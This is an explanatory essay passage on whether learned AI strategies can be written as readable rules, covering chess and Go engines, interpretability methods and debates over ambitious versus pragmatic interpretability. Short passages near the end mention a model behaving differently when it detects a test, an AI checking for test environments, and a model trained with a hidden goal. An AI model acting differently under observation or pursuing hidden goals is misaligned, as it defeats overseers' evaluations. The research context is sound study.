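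Stockfish kept the old function until July 2023 for positions where one side was far ahead, because speed mattered more than accuracy there. The function made up about a quarter of the program's code, and the developers estimated that removing it lowered the program's rating by roughly two points. That figure shows only that the old function had become redundant alongside the network. The gap in strength between the two had probably grown since 2020, because the developers had improved only the network.

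In 2020, using a readable evaluation function lowered playing strength by about 90 points. The search probably made up for some of the function's errors, and the test doesn't show how large the loss would have been without search.

### Hand-written Go programs

Go programmers had much less success with written knowledge. Programs of the 1990s, such as Many Faces of Go, combined libraries of patterns, rules about which groups of stones were safe, and small searches of local fights. In 1998 Martin Müller, a strong amateur who also wrote Go programs, gave Many Faces of Go a head start of 29 stones and still won.

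From 2006, Go programs improved greatly by replacing hand-written evaluation with large numbers of simulated games, played to the end partly at random. One of them, Pachi, reached the level of a good amateur. In 2016 DeepMind reported that a network from its program AlphaGo, using no search, had won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, which simulated 100,000 games for each move.

In 2017, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 with its network alone. The version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion was rated 3,144 with search. AlphaGo Zero's network alone was therefore near professional level, which no hand-written Go program had approached.

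This comparison is less controlled than the one for Stockfish because the Go programs also differed in search methods and hardware, but the gap is far larger than in chess. One likely reason is that counting the pieces in chess already gives a rough idea of who is winning, and a search can correct many of the errors in that estimate. In Go, the value of a stone depends on whether its group will survive, which can take dozens of moves to settle.

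### Programs written by language models

Language models can write strategies much faster than people can, and they can draw on textbook solutions to many tasks. Zheng, Ren and He (2026), in *Program Distillation*, gave language models 27 control tasks, including Pong, blackjack and several walking robots. For each task, the model wrote a program and repeatedly revised it based on how it performed. The best program then ran without the language model.

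On a scale from 0 to 1, the simple starting programs averaged 0.204. The best language model raised their average to 0.728, compared with 0.656 for networks trained by PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Most of the advantage came from the 11 tasks with a fixed set of actions, where the improved programs averaged 0.864 and the networks 0.733. In the 16 tasks that require continuous adjustments, such as controlling a robot's joints, the programs averaged 0.633 and the networks 0.603.

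These networks had only two layers of 64 units and learned for at most a million steps per task, in a single training run. The result shows that programs can compete with small, briefly trained networks, but it doesn't show that they can match the strongest known ones. One language model scored between 0.466 and 0.722 depending on which tools it used to run and revise its programs. Changing a program's structure helped slightly less often than adjusting its constants, but usually brought larger gains.

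In 2025, Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a language model a description of a board game, and it wrote Python code, known as a world model, for the legal moves and their consequences. A standard search algorithm then used the code to look ahead and choose moves. In nine of ten games, this combination played at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that chose its moves directly.

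This makes it easier to get a playing program for an unfamiliar game, but the strategy is again a set of rules plus a search. Language models have also written evaluation functions for board games, but Eberhardinger and colleagues object that these don't fully explain the moves because they still depend on a search. For control tasks, Zheng and colleagues' programs are evidence that readable code can achieve more than earlier methods suggested. Nobody appears to have published a program of this kind that matches a strong network at chess or Go and doesn't itself contain a network.

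### When a simple model loses nothing

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued since 2019 that people often accept an unreadable model without checking whether a simple one would do as well. In her best-known example, she and colleagues found a rule list that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system that uses a questionnaire with over 100 items. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

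Rudin's general argument is that if a great many different models are nearly as accurate as the best one, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Finding it can still be difficult, and SPOT cites Rudin as calling the search for the best small trees and similar models the main challenge in the field.

Lesia Semenova, Rudin and colleagues explained why this should be common when data are noisy, meaning that similar cases often have different outcomes. A complicated model fits accidents in the training data and does worse on new cases, so analysts who test on new cases end up choosing simpler types of model. Within a simpler type, a larger share of the possible models perform nearly as well as the best one, which makes a good one easier to find. The researchers proved parts of this argument for certain kinds of model and supported it with experiments on standard data sets.

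Noise also reduces how much accuracy a simple rule loses through its errors. Suppose the more likely outcome happens in 70 per cent of cases of each type. A perfect model would be right 70 per cent of the time. A simple rule that picks the less likely outcome in a tenth of cases would be right 66 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3), a loss of four percentage points. Without noise, the same rule would lose ten.

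The evidence for Rudin's view comes mainly from tables whose columns already have a clear meaning, such as criminal records, credit histories and medical measurements. Rudin and two colleagues also proved a result for control tasks, that a small oblique tree can always find the best route in a certain class of mazes. Kohler and colleagues object that nobody checked whether people could understand such trees.

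The argument from noise doesn't apply to perfect play in chess or Go, because each position has an exact result and an opponent can steer the game towards positions where a rule is wrong.

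## Why do perception and language resist short rules?

The rules of chess and Go each fit on a page, and they determine perfect play, given enough time to work it out. Nothing that short determines which images show a dog. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image networks, consists of 150,528 numbers (three colour values per pixel). To recognise dogs in such photographs, a program needs information about how they look from behind, in snow or under a blanket, which it can't calculate from a definition.

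### How far the contrast with Go holds

The contrast is weaker for a Go player with limited time. Finzi and colleagues show why with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and the states of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so eight bits specify the rule.

The researchers trained networks to predict the row several steps later, and let some of them write out the rows in between. Above a certain amount of computing power, the networks that could write out these rows suddenly did better than the others, probably because they had learned to apply the rule repeatedly. With less computing power, the networks that predicted the final row directly did better. They had probably learned which shapes travel along the row and what happens when two collide, which takes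 much more than eight bits to describe.

A Go network can't play every game out to the end either, so it probably needs a large store of knowledge about shapes on the board, even though all of that knowledge follows from the rules. But a short self-play procedure can regenerate a Go network's knowledge, while nobody has such a procedure for a dog recogniser. Finzi and colleagues suggest that a simple program might in principle model natural data by simulating the laws of physics, though this would take an unattainable amount of computation. That program would still need information about which of the many possible histories produced dogs, and which animals people call dogs.

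Some perceptual tasks do have compact physical descriptions. Two cameras side by side can measure the distance to an object with the formula

distance = f × B / d

Here f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras, and d is how far the object shifts from one picture to the other. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a gap of 10 centimetres and a shift of 20 pixels, the object is 5 metres away. The formula works only after a program has found the same point in both pictures, which is hard on a blank wall or among hundreds of similar leaves.

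A short program can also draw a realistic picture from a list of objects and lights, but recovering the list from the picture is harder. Finzi and colleagues measured this kind of asymmetry with another cellular automaton. They hid some of the starting cells from a network trained to predict the result. The computation needed for training grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if the network had to try every way of filling them in.

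They also compared how much structure networks extract from different data with the same computing power. Web text yielded the most, followed by chess games and then small photographs. Over 99 per cent of the information in the photographs was unpredictable detail. The networks had to predict every pixel, and most pixels have no bearing on what a picture shows, so the ranking doesn't mean that recognising objects is easier than chess. But the amount of unpredictable detail does mean that a photograph's size is a poor measure of how much a recogniser has to store.

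### Faces, blocks and Cyc

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was that people can recognise a familiar face among thousands but usually can't explain how. If he was right, programmers couldn't get the rules of seeing just by asking people how they do it.

Early researchers in computer vision expected fast progress. In 1966, a group at MIT planned to build a significant part of a visual system over one summer, with students doing much of the work. Some elegant early results were about line drawings of blocks. In 1971, David Huffman and Max Clowes independently worked out that each line in such a drawing can represent a ridge, a groove, or an edge that hides something on one side or the other. With these four labels, the four basic kinds of junction have 208 conceivable labellings, but only 18 can occur if exactly three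 surfaces meet at every corner of a block. A program that allows only those 18 can often work out the solid shape from the drawing.

These rules are short and readable, and they follow from geometry, but they need a perfect drawing. Programs that looked for lines in photographs missed some and added false ones because of shadows, scratches and texture. David Waltz extended the rules to cover shadows and cracks, which made the list many times longer.

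Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 as an attempt to write down everyday knowledge. Its staff entered statements by hand in a logical language, such as that a person can't be in two places at once. An early estimate was that it would need about 250,000 rules. By 2017, according to its developers, Cyc contained 24.5 million rules and facts about 1.5 million terms, and had taken over a thousand person-years of work. A person can check any single entry or chain of deduction, but reading every entry at ten seconds each would take nearly eight years without a break, so the whole is far outside Michie's human window. Cyc did not learn to read ordinary text as well as later language models, which shows how difficult the project was but doesn't prove that a better-chosen set of rules would also fail.

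### Curve detectors rebuilt by hand

Researchers have had more success with small parts of trained networks. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google developed in 2014. Ten of its neurons detect curves, each in a different orientation. The group explained in an earlier article, *Curve Detectors*, that it chose curves because most researchers already agreed that the first layer of such networks often detects edges, and curves are only a modest step beyond edges. Artificial curves are also easy to generate for tests.

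The network detects a curve in stages. The first layer responds to short stretches of edge at particular angles. Later layers combine these into lines and slight curves. A curve neuron has positive weights for the lines and slight curves that lie along the arc it detects, so it responds most when all of them are present.

To test this account, one of the researchers built a network from scratch, using a small Python program to set the weights of hundreds of neurons in five layers. The program followed the account and did not copy the original weights. When shown artificial curves, the hand-made neurons responded much like the real ones over a range of sizes and orientations. They handled colours and textures less well.

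The hand-made network has around 50,000 weights, but symmetry makes it short to describe. The ten curve detectors are roughly the same design rotated to different angles, and many of the neurons that feed into them are also rotated versions of one another. Someone who understands one version can derive the others, which reduces the amount to explain by a factor of about 50.

This is strong evidence that people can write down part of perception, since the researchers could rebuild that part from their own explanation. But it makes up less than one per cent of InceptionV1's roughly seven million weights, and anyone could already describe a curve in words. Later stages are harder to describe. CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, can often identify photographs taken in San Francisco. Its researchers looked for a neuron that represents the city, or for a combination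 such as "California" plus "city", and found neither.

### Adding up small patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) simplified how a network combines evidence from different parts of a picture. Their networks, called BagNets, calculate how strongly each small square patch of the picture suggests each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They then average these scores over all the patches and rank the categories by the result. They ignore where the patches are, so five separate wheels would count as better evidence for a bicycle than a whole bicycle with two.

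The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the correct category is among the program's first five choices.

| Method | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best methods of this type before deep learning | up to 75% |
| BagNet with patches of 17 by 17 pixels | 80.5% |
| BagNet with patches of 33 by 33 pixels | 87.6% |
| VGG-16, an ordinary image network | 90.1% |

With 33-pixel patches, each covering about a fiftieth of the picture, the BagNet's accuracy is only 2.5 percentage points below VGG-16's, though the gap to the stronger networks that already existed in 2019 was larger. One can also see exactly how much each patch contributed. The patches that most suggested a tench, a large fish, often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. In one photograph, both the BagNet and VGG-16 mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple,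 and the BagNet's strongest evidence was the green edges of sliced cucumber.

"Average the evidence from the patches and pick the highest" is a short rule, but it relies on a score for every possible patch. A 33×33-pixel patch contains 3,267 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are about 10⁷⁸⁶⁸ different patches. That is too many to list, so BagNet calculates the scores with a deep network that uses 2,048 features per patch. Brendel and Bethge use "interpretable" only for the way the patches are combined. The network that scores a single patch is as hard to read as any other. AlphaZero's one-line search formula depends on a network in the same way.

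Brendel and Bethge argue that ordinary networks also rely mainly on small local features. When they scrambled pictures to destroy the overall shapes but keep the textures, VGG-16's accuracy fell only to 79.4 per cent, although people found many of the pictures hard to recognise. VGG-16 also treated parts of a picture almost independently when they were more than about 30 pixels apart. But deeper and more accurate networks combined distant parts more, so the averaging rule describes them less well.

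### How much a language model can store

Some parts of a language have short rules, such as adding "-ed" to form the English past tense, with a list of some 200 irregular verbs. But a language model also needs facts, such as that Austin is the capital of Texas, which can't be worked out from rules of grammar.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information a model's weights can hold. They trained small models on random strings of 64 tokens, with 2,048 possibilities for each token. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, each token contains 11 bits and each string 704. Random strings have no pattern, so a model can predict them only by storing them. The amount stored is

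information in the strings − information still needed to reconstruct them with the model's help

As the researchers added more strings, this amount rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the limit was about 25 million bits, the content of roughly 36,000 strings. Across all the models, the capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could hold 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes, less than a quarter of the 2 gigabytes its weights take up at 16 bits each. Using 32 bits per weight instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra space stored nothing useful. The figure for a billion parameters is an extrapolation, because the models in this experiment had at most 20 million. It is also a lower limit, since a better training method might fit more into the same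 weights.

The rate depends on what the model has to store. An earlier experiment by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, which used made-up facts instead of random strings, gave about 2 bits per parameter, or 250 megabytes for a billion parameters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for models that had to memorise random labels, or 100 megabytes for a model of the same size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take around a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

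These figures don't measure how much a model trained on ordinary text has actually stored. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a 2024 model from Meta, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could keep one bit for every 520 tokens, so it had to discard nearly everything or replace it with general patterns. Morris and colleagues saw the same change on a small scale, in models that memorised individual pieces of text until they ran out of capacity and only then began to do better on new text.

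A model with a large capacity can still have a short description if its weights store something regular, such as Bouton's rule for Nim. In language, though, many of the stored items are unrelated, so a complete set of rules would have to list each one. Suzuki and Wang's limit on faithful explanations applies to the part of a model that stores these unrelated items. At the reading speed they assume, a person reading day and night would need about 11 months to get through 3.6 billion bits.

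### From Dallas to Austin

Researchers can sometimes find the steps a language model takes to reach a particular answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) does this for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A single neuron in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's layers of neurons, using the method described in *Circuit Tracing*. The substitute has 30 million features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept, and only a few are active at a time.

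For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to the others and to the answer. They remove the minor contributions, group similar features by hand, and draw what is left as a diagram called an attribution graph.

In one example, the model completes a statement about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin", though a more direct path from Dallas to Austin also contributes. To check the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California features instead. The model then answered "Sacramento".

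The steps form a short rule: find the state, then name its capital. Using this rule without the model requires a list of cities with their states and another of states with their capitals. The attribution graph shows that the model looks up the state and then the capital, but the graph covers only the entries used for one prompt.

The same method showed that the model activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before writing a line of poetry to rhyme with "grab it". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

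Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. The published examples come from these successes, and even those examples capture only a small part of what the model does. The substitute model doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so each graph includes "error" terms that nobody can interpret. The method also takes as given the attention patterns, which determine what information moves from one word to another. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that a faithful description of the model's mechanisms would apparently require an "overwhelmingly large causal graph".

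Interpreting one graph usually took a trained person an hour or two, so in 2026 several teams tried to automate the work. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave descriptions of the features to a language model, which sorted them into groups. For prompts like the one about Dallas, it found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 cases. By automatic measures, its groups were as interpretable as those made by people. They then ran it on 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia and had another language model pick out interesting graphs for people to examine. The 97 per cent isn't comparable with the earlier figure of a quarter, because it comes from a type of prompt whose intermediate step was already known.

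Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the descriptions as well. Their program groups features by what activates them and what they affect, then has a language model write and score an explanation of each group. It found groups of features in Llama 3.1 8B responsible for a trick that gets the model to give harmful advice, and changing these groups changed the model's behaviour. Automation makes describing many graphs much less work, but it produces more descriptions than anyone can read.

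### Training a model to be readable

Another approach is to train a model whose weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so there is less to trace.

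The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance at a fixed level. The remaining part, called a circuit, was on average about 16 times smaller than the circuit in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark, single or double. The circuit that does this has 12 nodes (neurons and other small components) and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the quoted text, an attention component finds the opening mark and copies its type. The circuit is a complete short rule, and the researchers could write down every weight it uses.

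Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 connections, decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and chooses two if the average is high enough, whereas a programmer would count the brackets still open. Suppose a simple list has one opening bracket in 10 tokens, an average of 0.1. A nested list has two opening brackets, but if it is 100 tokens long, the average is only 0.02. The model should therefore close a long nested list with only one bracket, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting errors that counting would never produce is good evidence that the explanation is faithful.

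Each circuit took a researcher about a day to examine, and the researchers chose circuits that looked simple. Even the bracket circuit has 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the researchers doubted that anyone could have traced it without knowing the task in advance.

With the model's total size fixed, setting more weights to zero makes its circuits smaller and easier to read, but its predictions worse. A larger model can have both smaller circuits and better predictions, but weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think that larger models may need automatic interpretation, and that some complex abilities may have no simple description.

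*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in these models can be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models. One of the models tested was a coding model from Gao and colleagues' work. But a model with ten million non-zero weights would need ten million explanations, and a reader would still have to work out what the weights do together.

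## What does this mean for explaining learned systems?

Because large networks have so many weights, some researchers conclude that a complete account of one is the wrong goal. Others still want a complete account, and many now look for explanations that are only good enough for a particular purpose.

### Studying networks from the top down

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue against seeking complete accounts of large networks. They compare these networks to the weather and the brain, complex systems whose huge numbers of parts affect one another weakly and nonlinearly. Meteorologists don't track single molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore recommend starting from patterns of activity across many of a network's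 neurons.

They also argue that leading models are probably too large to explain briefly. The weights of such a model take up terabytes, while an explanation that people could grasp would ideally fit in about a paragraph. If a paragraph were enough, they write, engineers could probably make the model orders of magnitude more efficient. This is a good reason to doubt one-paragraph explanations, but a book-length one would still be far shorter than the weights. Weights can also be much longer than what they encode, as in the network that adds modulo 113.

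They also argue that a compressed explanation loses the rare cases that no simple rule covers, and that these are often the dangerous ones. KataGo's weakness against rings of stones fits this argument. The bracket circuit in OpenAI's sparse model is a counterexample, because researchers used their understanding of it to correctly predict an unusual failure. A short explanation can cover rare cases if it describes what the network does, including its mistakes.

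Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from a decade of interpretability research "roughly nonexistent". Their examples include:

- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered for a decision. Some maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values.
- A neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence. With a different collection of text, it responded most to other kinds.
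- A 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. It took months to find a group of components involved in one task, and they did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
- Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into features. DeepMind gave them lower priority in March 2025, after they had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

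This record is good evidence that the methods had produced few practical tools by 2025, but weaker evidence about what is possible, because it leaves out the small networks whose learned strategies researchers have recovered and tested.

Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering as an alternative. Researchers might compare a model's activations on honest and dishonest statements, find the typical difference, and strengthen or weaken it while the model runs. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, and he and Hiscott credit it with making models more honest and more resistant to attack. Researchers can use it to control a property of the model without explaining how the model computes that property.

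### Computational irreducibility

In *The limited upside of interpretability*, Peter Park (2022) bases a similar view on computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if nobody can predict its outcome without going through the steps in between.

Cellular automata with similarly simple rules can differ in how easy they are to predict. In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1. Its state after 1,024 steps depends only on the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right at the start, and it will be 1 if exactly one of those was 1. Rule 110 looks just as simple, but Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that predicting it is P-complete, which makes a comparable shortcut very unlikely.

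Park argues that an advanced AI interacting with its surroundings will "plausibly" be irreducible, but he does not prove this for any trained network. He takes his reasons from ecologists, who regard ecosystems as irreducible because they are complex, because nobody can list in advance which features of an environment will matter, and because new niches keep appearing. A proof would be hard to get. For problems whose answers are quick to check, the largest proven lower limits on the number of gates a circuit needs are only a few times the number of input bits. Some small networks are clearly reducible, such as the recurrent networks that Michaud and colleagues turned into short Python programs.

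Park's cautionary example is the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain, which almost a thousand neuroscientists boycotted. He blames irreducibility for its failure. But Peter Dayan, the critic he quotes, called the simulation "radically premature", which leaves open that it could work later.

Useful predictions would still be possible if a learned system were irreducible. Physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules, and Park accepts that simplified models of an AI could give reliable but limited predictions. A commenter, whom Park addresses as Erik, replied that studying a network's internals might be a good way to get such predictions. Someone who roughly knows how AlphaZero works can predict that it will win, but nobody can predict its moves without running it. Similarly, a player who follows Bouton's rule from a winning position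 in Nim is certain to win, although nobody can predict the course of the game without knowing the opponent's moves.

Erik's other example was an AI that checks whether it is still in a test environment. If researchers found this check, they could change its result and watch how the AI behaved. He called this scenario unrealistically optimistic but saw nothing in Park's argument that ruled it out. Park remained somewhat pessimistic and preferred to make testing safer, much as virologists work in sealed laboratories.

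### Knowing everything the best Go program knows

At the other extreme, Daniel Filan (2021), in *Challenge*, asked researchers to "know everything that the best go bot knows about go". Filan was then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and the best public program was KataGo. He wanted a concrete goal that would require understanding how a network plans, as well as what it detects. He set these conditions:

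- The program must be the current best or practically as strong. Researchers may build a more readable one of their own if it is good enough.
- They should be able to predict how the program will respond to a new strategy without trying it out.
- They should be able to write a new program that plays just like it, without copying all its numbers.
- Understanding a program that was the best at some point after the challenge began earns a "silver medal".

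Filan's example of a strategy was mimic Go, in which one player copies the other's moves on the opposite side of the board. The attack on KataGo that used rings of stones would have been an even better test. Anyone who had met Filan's conditions for that version of KataGo should have known how it would respond to the attack.

Donald Hobson, a commenter, objected that a program might have learned a huge number of rules of the form "in this situation, move here". A person could inspect a few of them and understand how training produces such rules, but couldn't take them all in. Filan doubted that networks work quite like this, because networks that memorise random data learn at a different pace from ordinary ones. He also thought someone could probably train a top program that didn't rely on such a list.

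Hobson also pointed out that many of a program's choices depend on the random seed. A second program, trained in nearly the same way, might be just as strong but choose different moves in many positions. Nobody could work out the first program's choices from principles, so the only way to reproduce them would be to copy its numbers. Filan replied that he would accept an inexact description if it captured all the relevant details. This goal is more realistic, but it leaves open which details are relevant. The effect of the seed also varies by task. Networks trained to add modulo 59 can learn different methods, while all 151 networks in an experiment on finding the largest of four numbers learned much the same one.

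Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thought Filan was in effect asking people to revive "good old-fashioned AI", in which programmers write knowledge as explicit statements, as in Cyc. He compared the task to turning an athlete's instincts into sentences. Filan answered that the sentences could be as loose as "it's a good idea to do x in case y". He conceded that success would take a "massive heroic effort" and said he would be surprised if it took less than ten person-years. Ngo said he was being unusually critical because several plans for AI safety had come to depend on optimistic expectations about interpretability.

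In the LessWrong discussion of *Challenge*, the commenter interstice suggested that some of the program's knowledge might be a weighted sum of 20,000 features of the board. The weights would be whatever numbers best predicted wins, with no pattern that would allow a shorter description. Interstice also asked what it would mean to understand a chess endgame table beyond knowing how to compute it. Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, proposed scoring people on how well they predicted the program's moves, but noted that one would have to ban them from running a copy of the program. Filan was thinking of knowledge that people could state.

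### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Some researchers still aim for a complete account, an approach they call ambitious interpretability. They argue that partial understanding can't exclude hidden failures or deception in future systems, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, proposes starting with tests that current methods can pass and gradually making them stricter. One test is whether a description of a feature lets someone predict when it will be active. Another is whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, so that removing the circuit destroys the behaviour and removing everything else leaves it intact. Gao acknowledges that present tools fall far short of a complete account.

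Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* cites the circuits and regular patterns found so far as reasons to be confident that engineers can build understandable frontier models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has a commercial interest in this being true. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field as guided by the belief that an understandable account exists, and suggests that theorists help make the field's core assumptions precise.

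Neel Nanda led the study that worked out the addition network, but he has since lost confidence that anyone can do the same for large models. Introducing a 2025 interview with him, Wiblin said Nanda thought the most ambitious vision for understanding such models was probably dead. *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as seeing no realistic prospect of enough understanding for "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want".

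In December 2025, his team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from complete reverse engineering. It now works on proxy tasks, which researchers can test on today's models and which resemble problems they expect in more powerful ones. In one such task, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams who didn't know the goal to find it. Three teams succeeded.

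Barez and colleagues give another example of pragmatic work. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it detected signs of a test, which made safety test results hard to interpret. Researchers found a pattern of activity connected with this awareness and suppressed it to see how the model behaved without it. They didn't need to know how the model recognised a test.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that researchers can rarely predict how the most important discoveries will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have planned the applications of their theories. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns instead that pragmatists may claim success on easy proxies and avoid harder questions about whether their results generalise.

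The disagreement is partly philosophical. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as a search for the one true algorithm inside a network, and proposes judging explanations by whether they help people predict and control the network. The Clock and Pizza networks suggest that the true algorithm can also matter in practice. Only the Pizza method has trouble with numbers nearly opposite each other on the circle, so someone who wants to predict a network's errors needs to know which method it uses.

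### Answering one question at a time

Several people who thought Filan's goal unattainable supported a weaker version of it. Nisan, another commenter, doubted that one person could hold in mind all the knowledge in a strong Go program, but imagined a system that would correctly explain any move, position or principle on request. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, called this the "lazy" version in the LessWrong discussion. He wrote that endgame tables are fairly easy to explain by that standard, because the answer to a question about a position can be "a win for White".

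That answer is true but gives no reason. The commenter gjm wanted an understandable explanation of almost any decision, with all the explanations fitting into one consistent framework. Without such a framework, a system could generate a new principle to justify each move. Nisan also asked whether someone could compress a Go program's knowledge into a one-year course for professionals. The course could leave out irrelevant details and use concepts the players already had. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas took a very short course of this kind.

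Answers can also differ in detail. For the Sokoban network, a brief answer is that it plans a path for each box before pushing it. A more detailed answer describes how its channels build and erase these paths, and the most detailed answer is the weights. The brief answer is enough to predict that extra time at the start may help on a hard level, but not what the network's next move will be.

Even a narrow question about a network can be hard to answer with certainty, because some other part of the network might affect the result. In language models, later components sometimes compensate when researchers switch off an earlier one. The researchers may then see little change and wrongly conclude that the earlier component was unimportant. To rule out such mistakes, they would have to show that no other part of the network invalidates the answer, which again requires knowing something about all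 of it.

### How understanding shortens a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much an explanation helps to prove something about a whole network. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention component and no ordinary layer of neurons. On average, the networks gave the right answer for 99.92 per cent of the 16,777,216 possible inputs.

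The networks pay more attention to larger numbers and copy the numbers they attend to. Adding 1 to a number multiplies its attention, relative to the others, by about 3.4. If the input is 30, 30, 30 and 31, the 31 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as each 30, which is more than the three 30s get together. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but the largest of the four numbers is that small in only about 0.01 per cent of inputs.

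Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy. It combines a general argument that a certain program never overstates a network's accuracy with a record of that program running on the network's weights. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in that record. The longest proof tries every input and finds the exact accuracy. Gross and colleagues chose four numbers because this proof would have taken too long with five, and it would be infeasible for a language model.

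A shorter proof considers only the largest number, the last number, and one other number at a time. For example, the input might be 50, 30, 40, 20. Attention forms a weighted average, so a mixture of 30 and 40 can't push the network further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two could by itself. If the network outputs 50 whenever the remaining places hold only 30s, only 40s, or copies of the 50 or the 20, it must also output 50 for the mixture. The program therefore checks on the order of 64³ cases instead of 64⁴. It also saves work by storing intermediate results.

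The shortest proofs use only two numbers at a time. They do this by taking the worst case for different parts of the network separately, which can make the estimate far too low. Suppose one part of the network adds 0 to the correct answer's lead when a quantity y is 1, and 10 when y is 2. Another part adds 10 when y is 1 and 0 when y is 2, give or take 1. The total is never below 9, but adding the two separate minimums gives 0 + (−1) = −1, as if y could be 1 in one part and 2 in the other.

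Researchers can fix this by moving the average contribution of the second part into the first before looking for the worst case. The first part then contributes 10 for either value of y, the second contributes at worst −1, and the guaranteed total is 9 again. This works only when the second part depends mainly on y, and researchers have to understand the network to know where that is true.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
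|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Two at a time, with averaging | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Two at a time, without averaging | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The last column counts the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the explanation is right. Without any explanation, these are 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs. The first step of understanding made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next step made the proof only 16 times shorter and lowered the guarantee by another 25 points.

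More accurate explanations gave better guarantees even when the proofs were about the same length. Some of the proofs treated attention as if it depended only on the size of the number attended to. In the networks, this pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. The guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher for networks where this pattern was stronger relative to the others.

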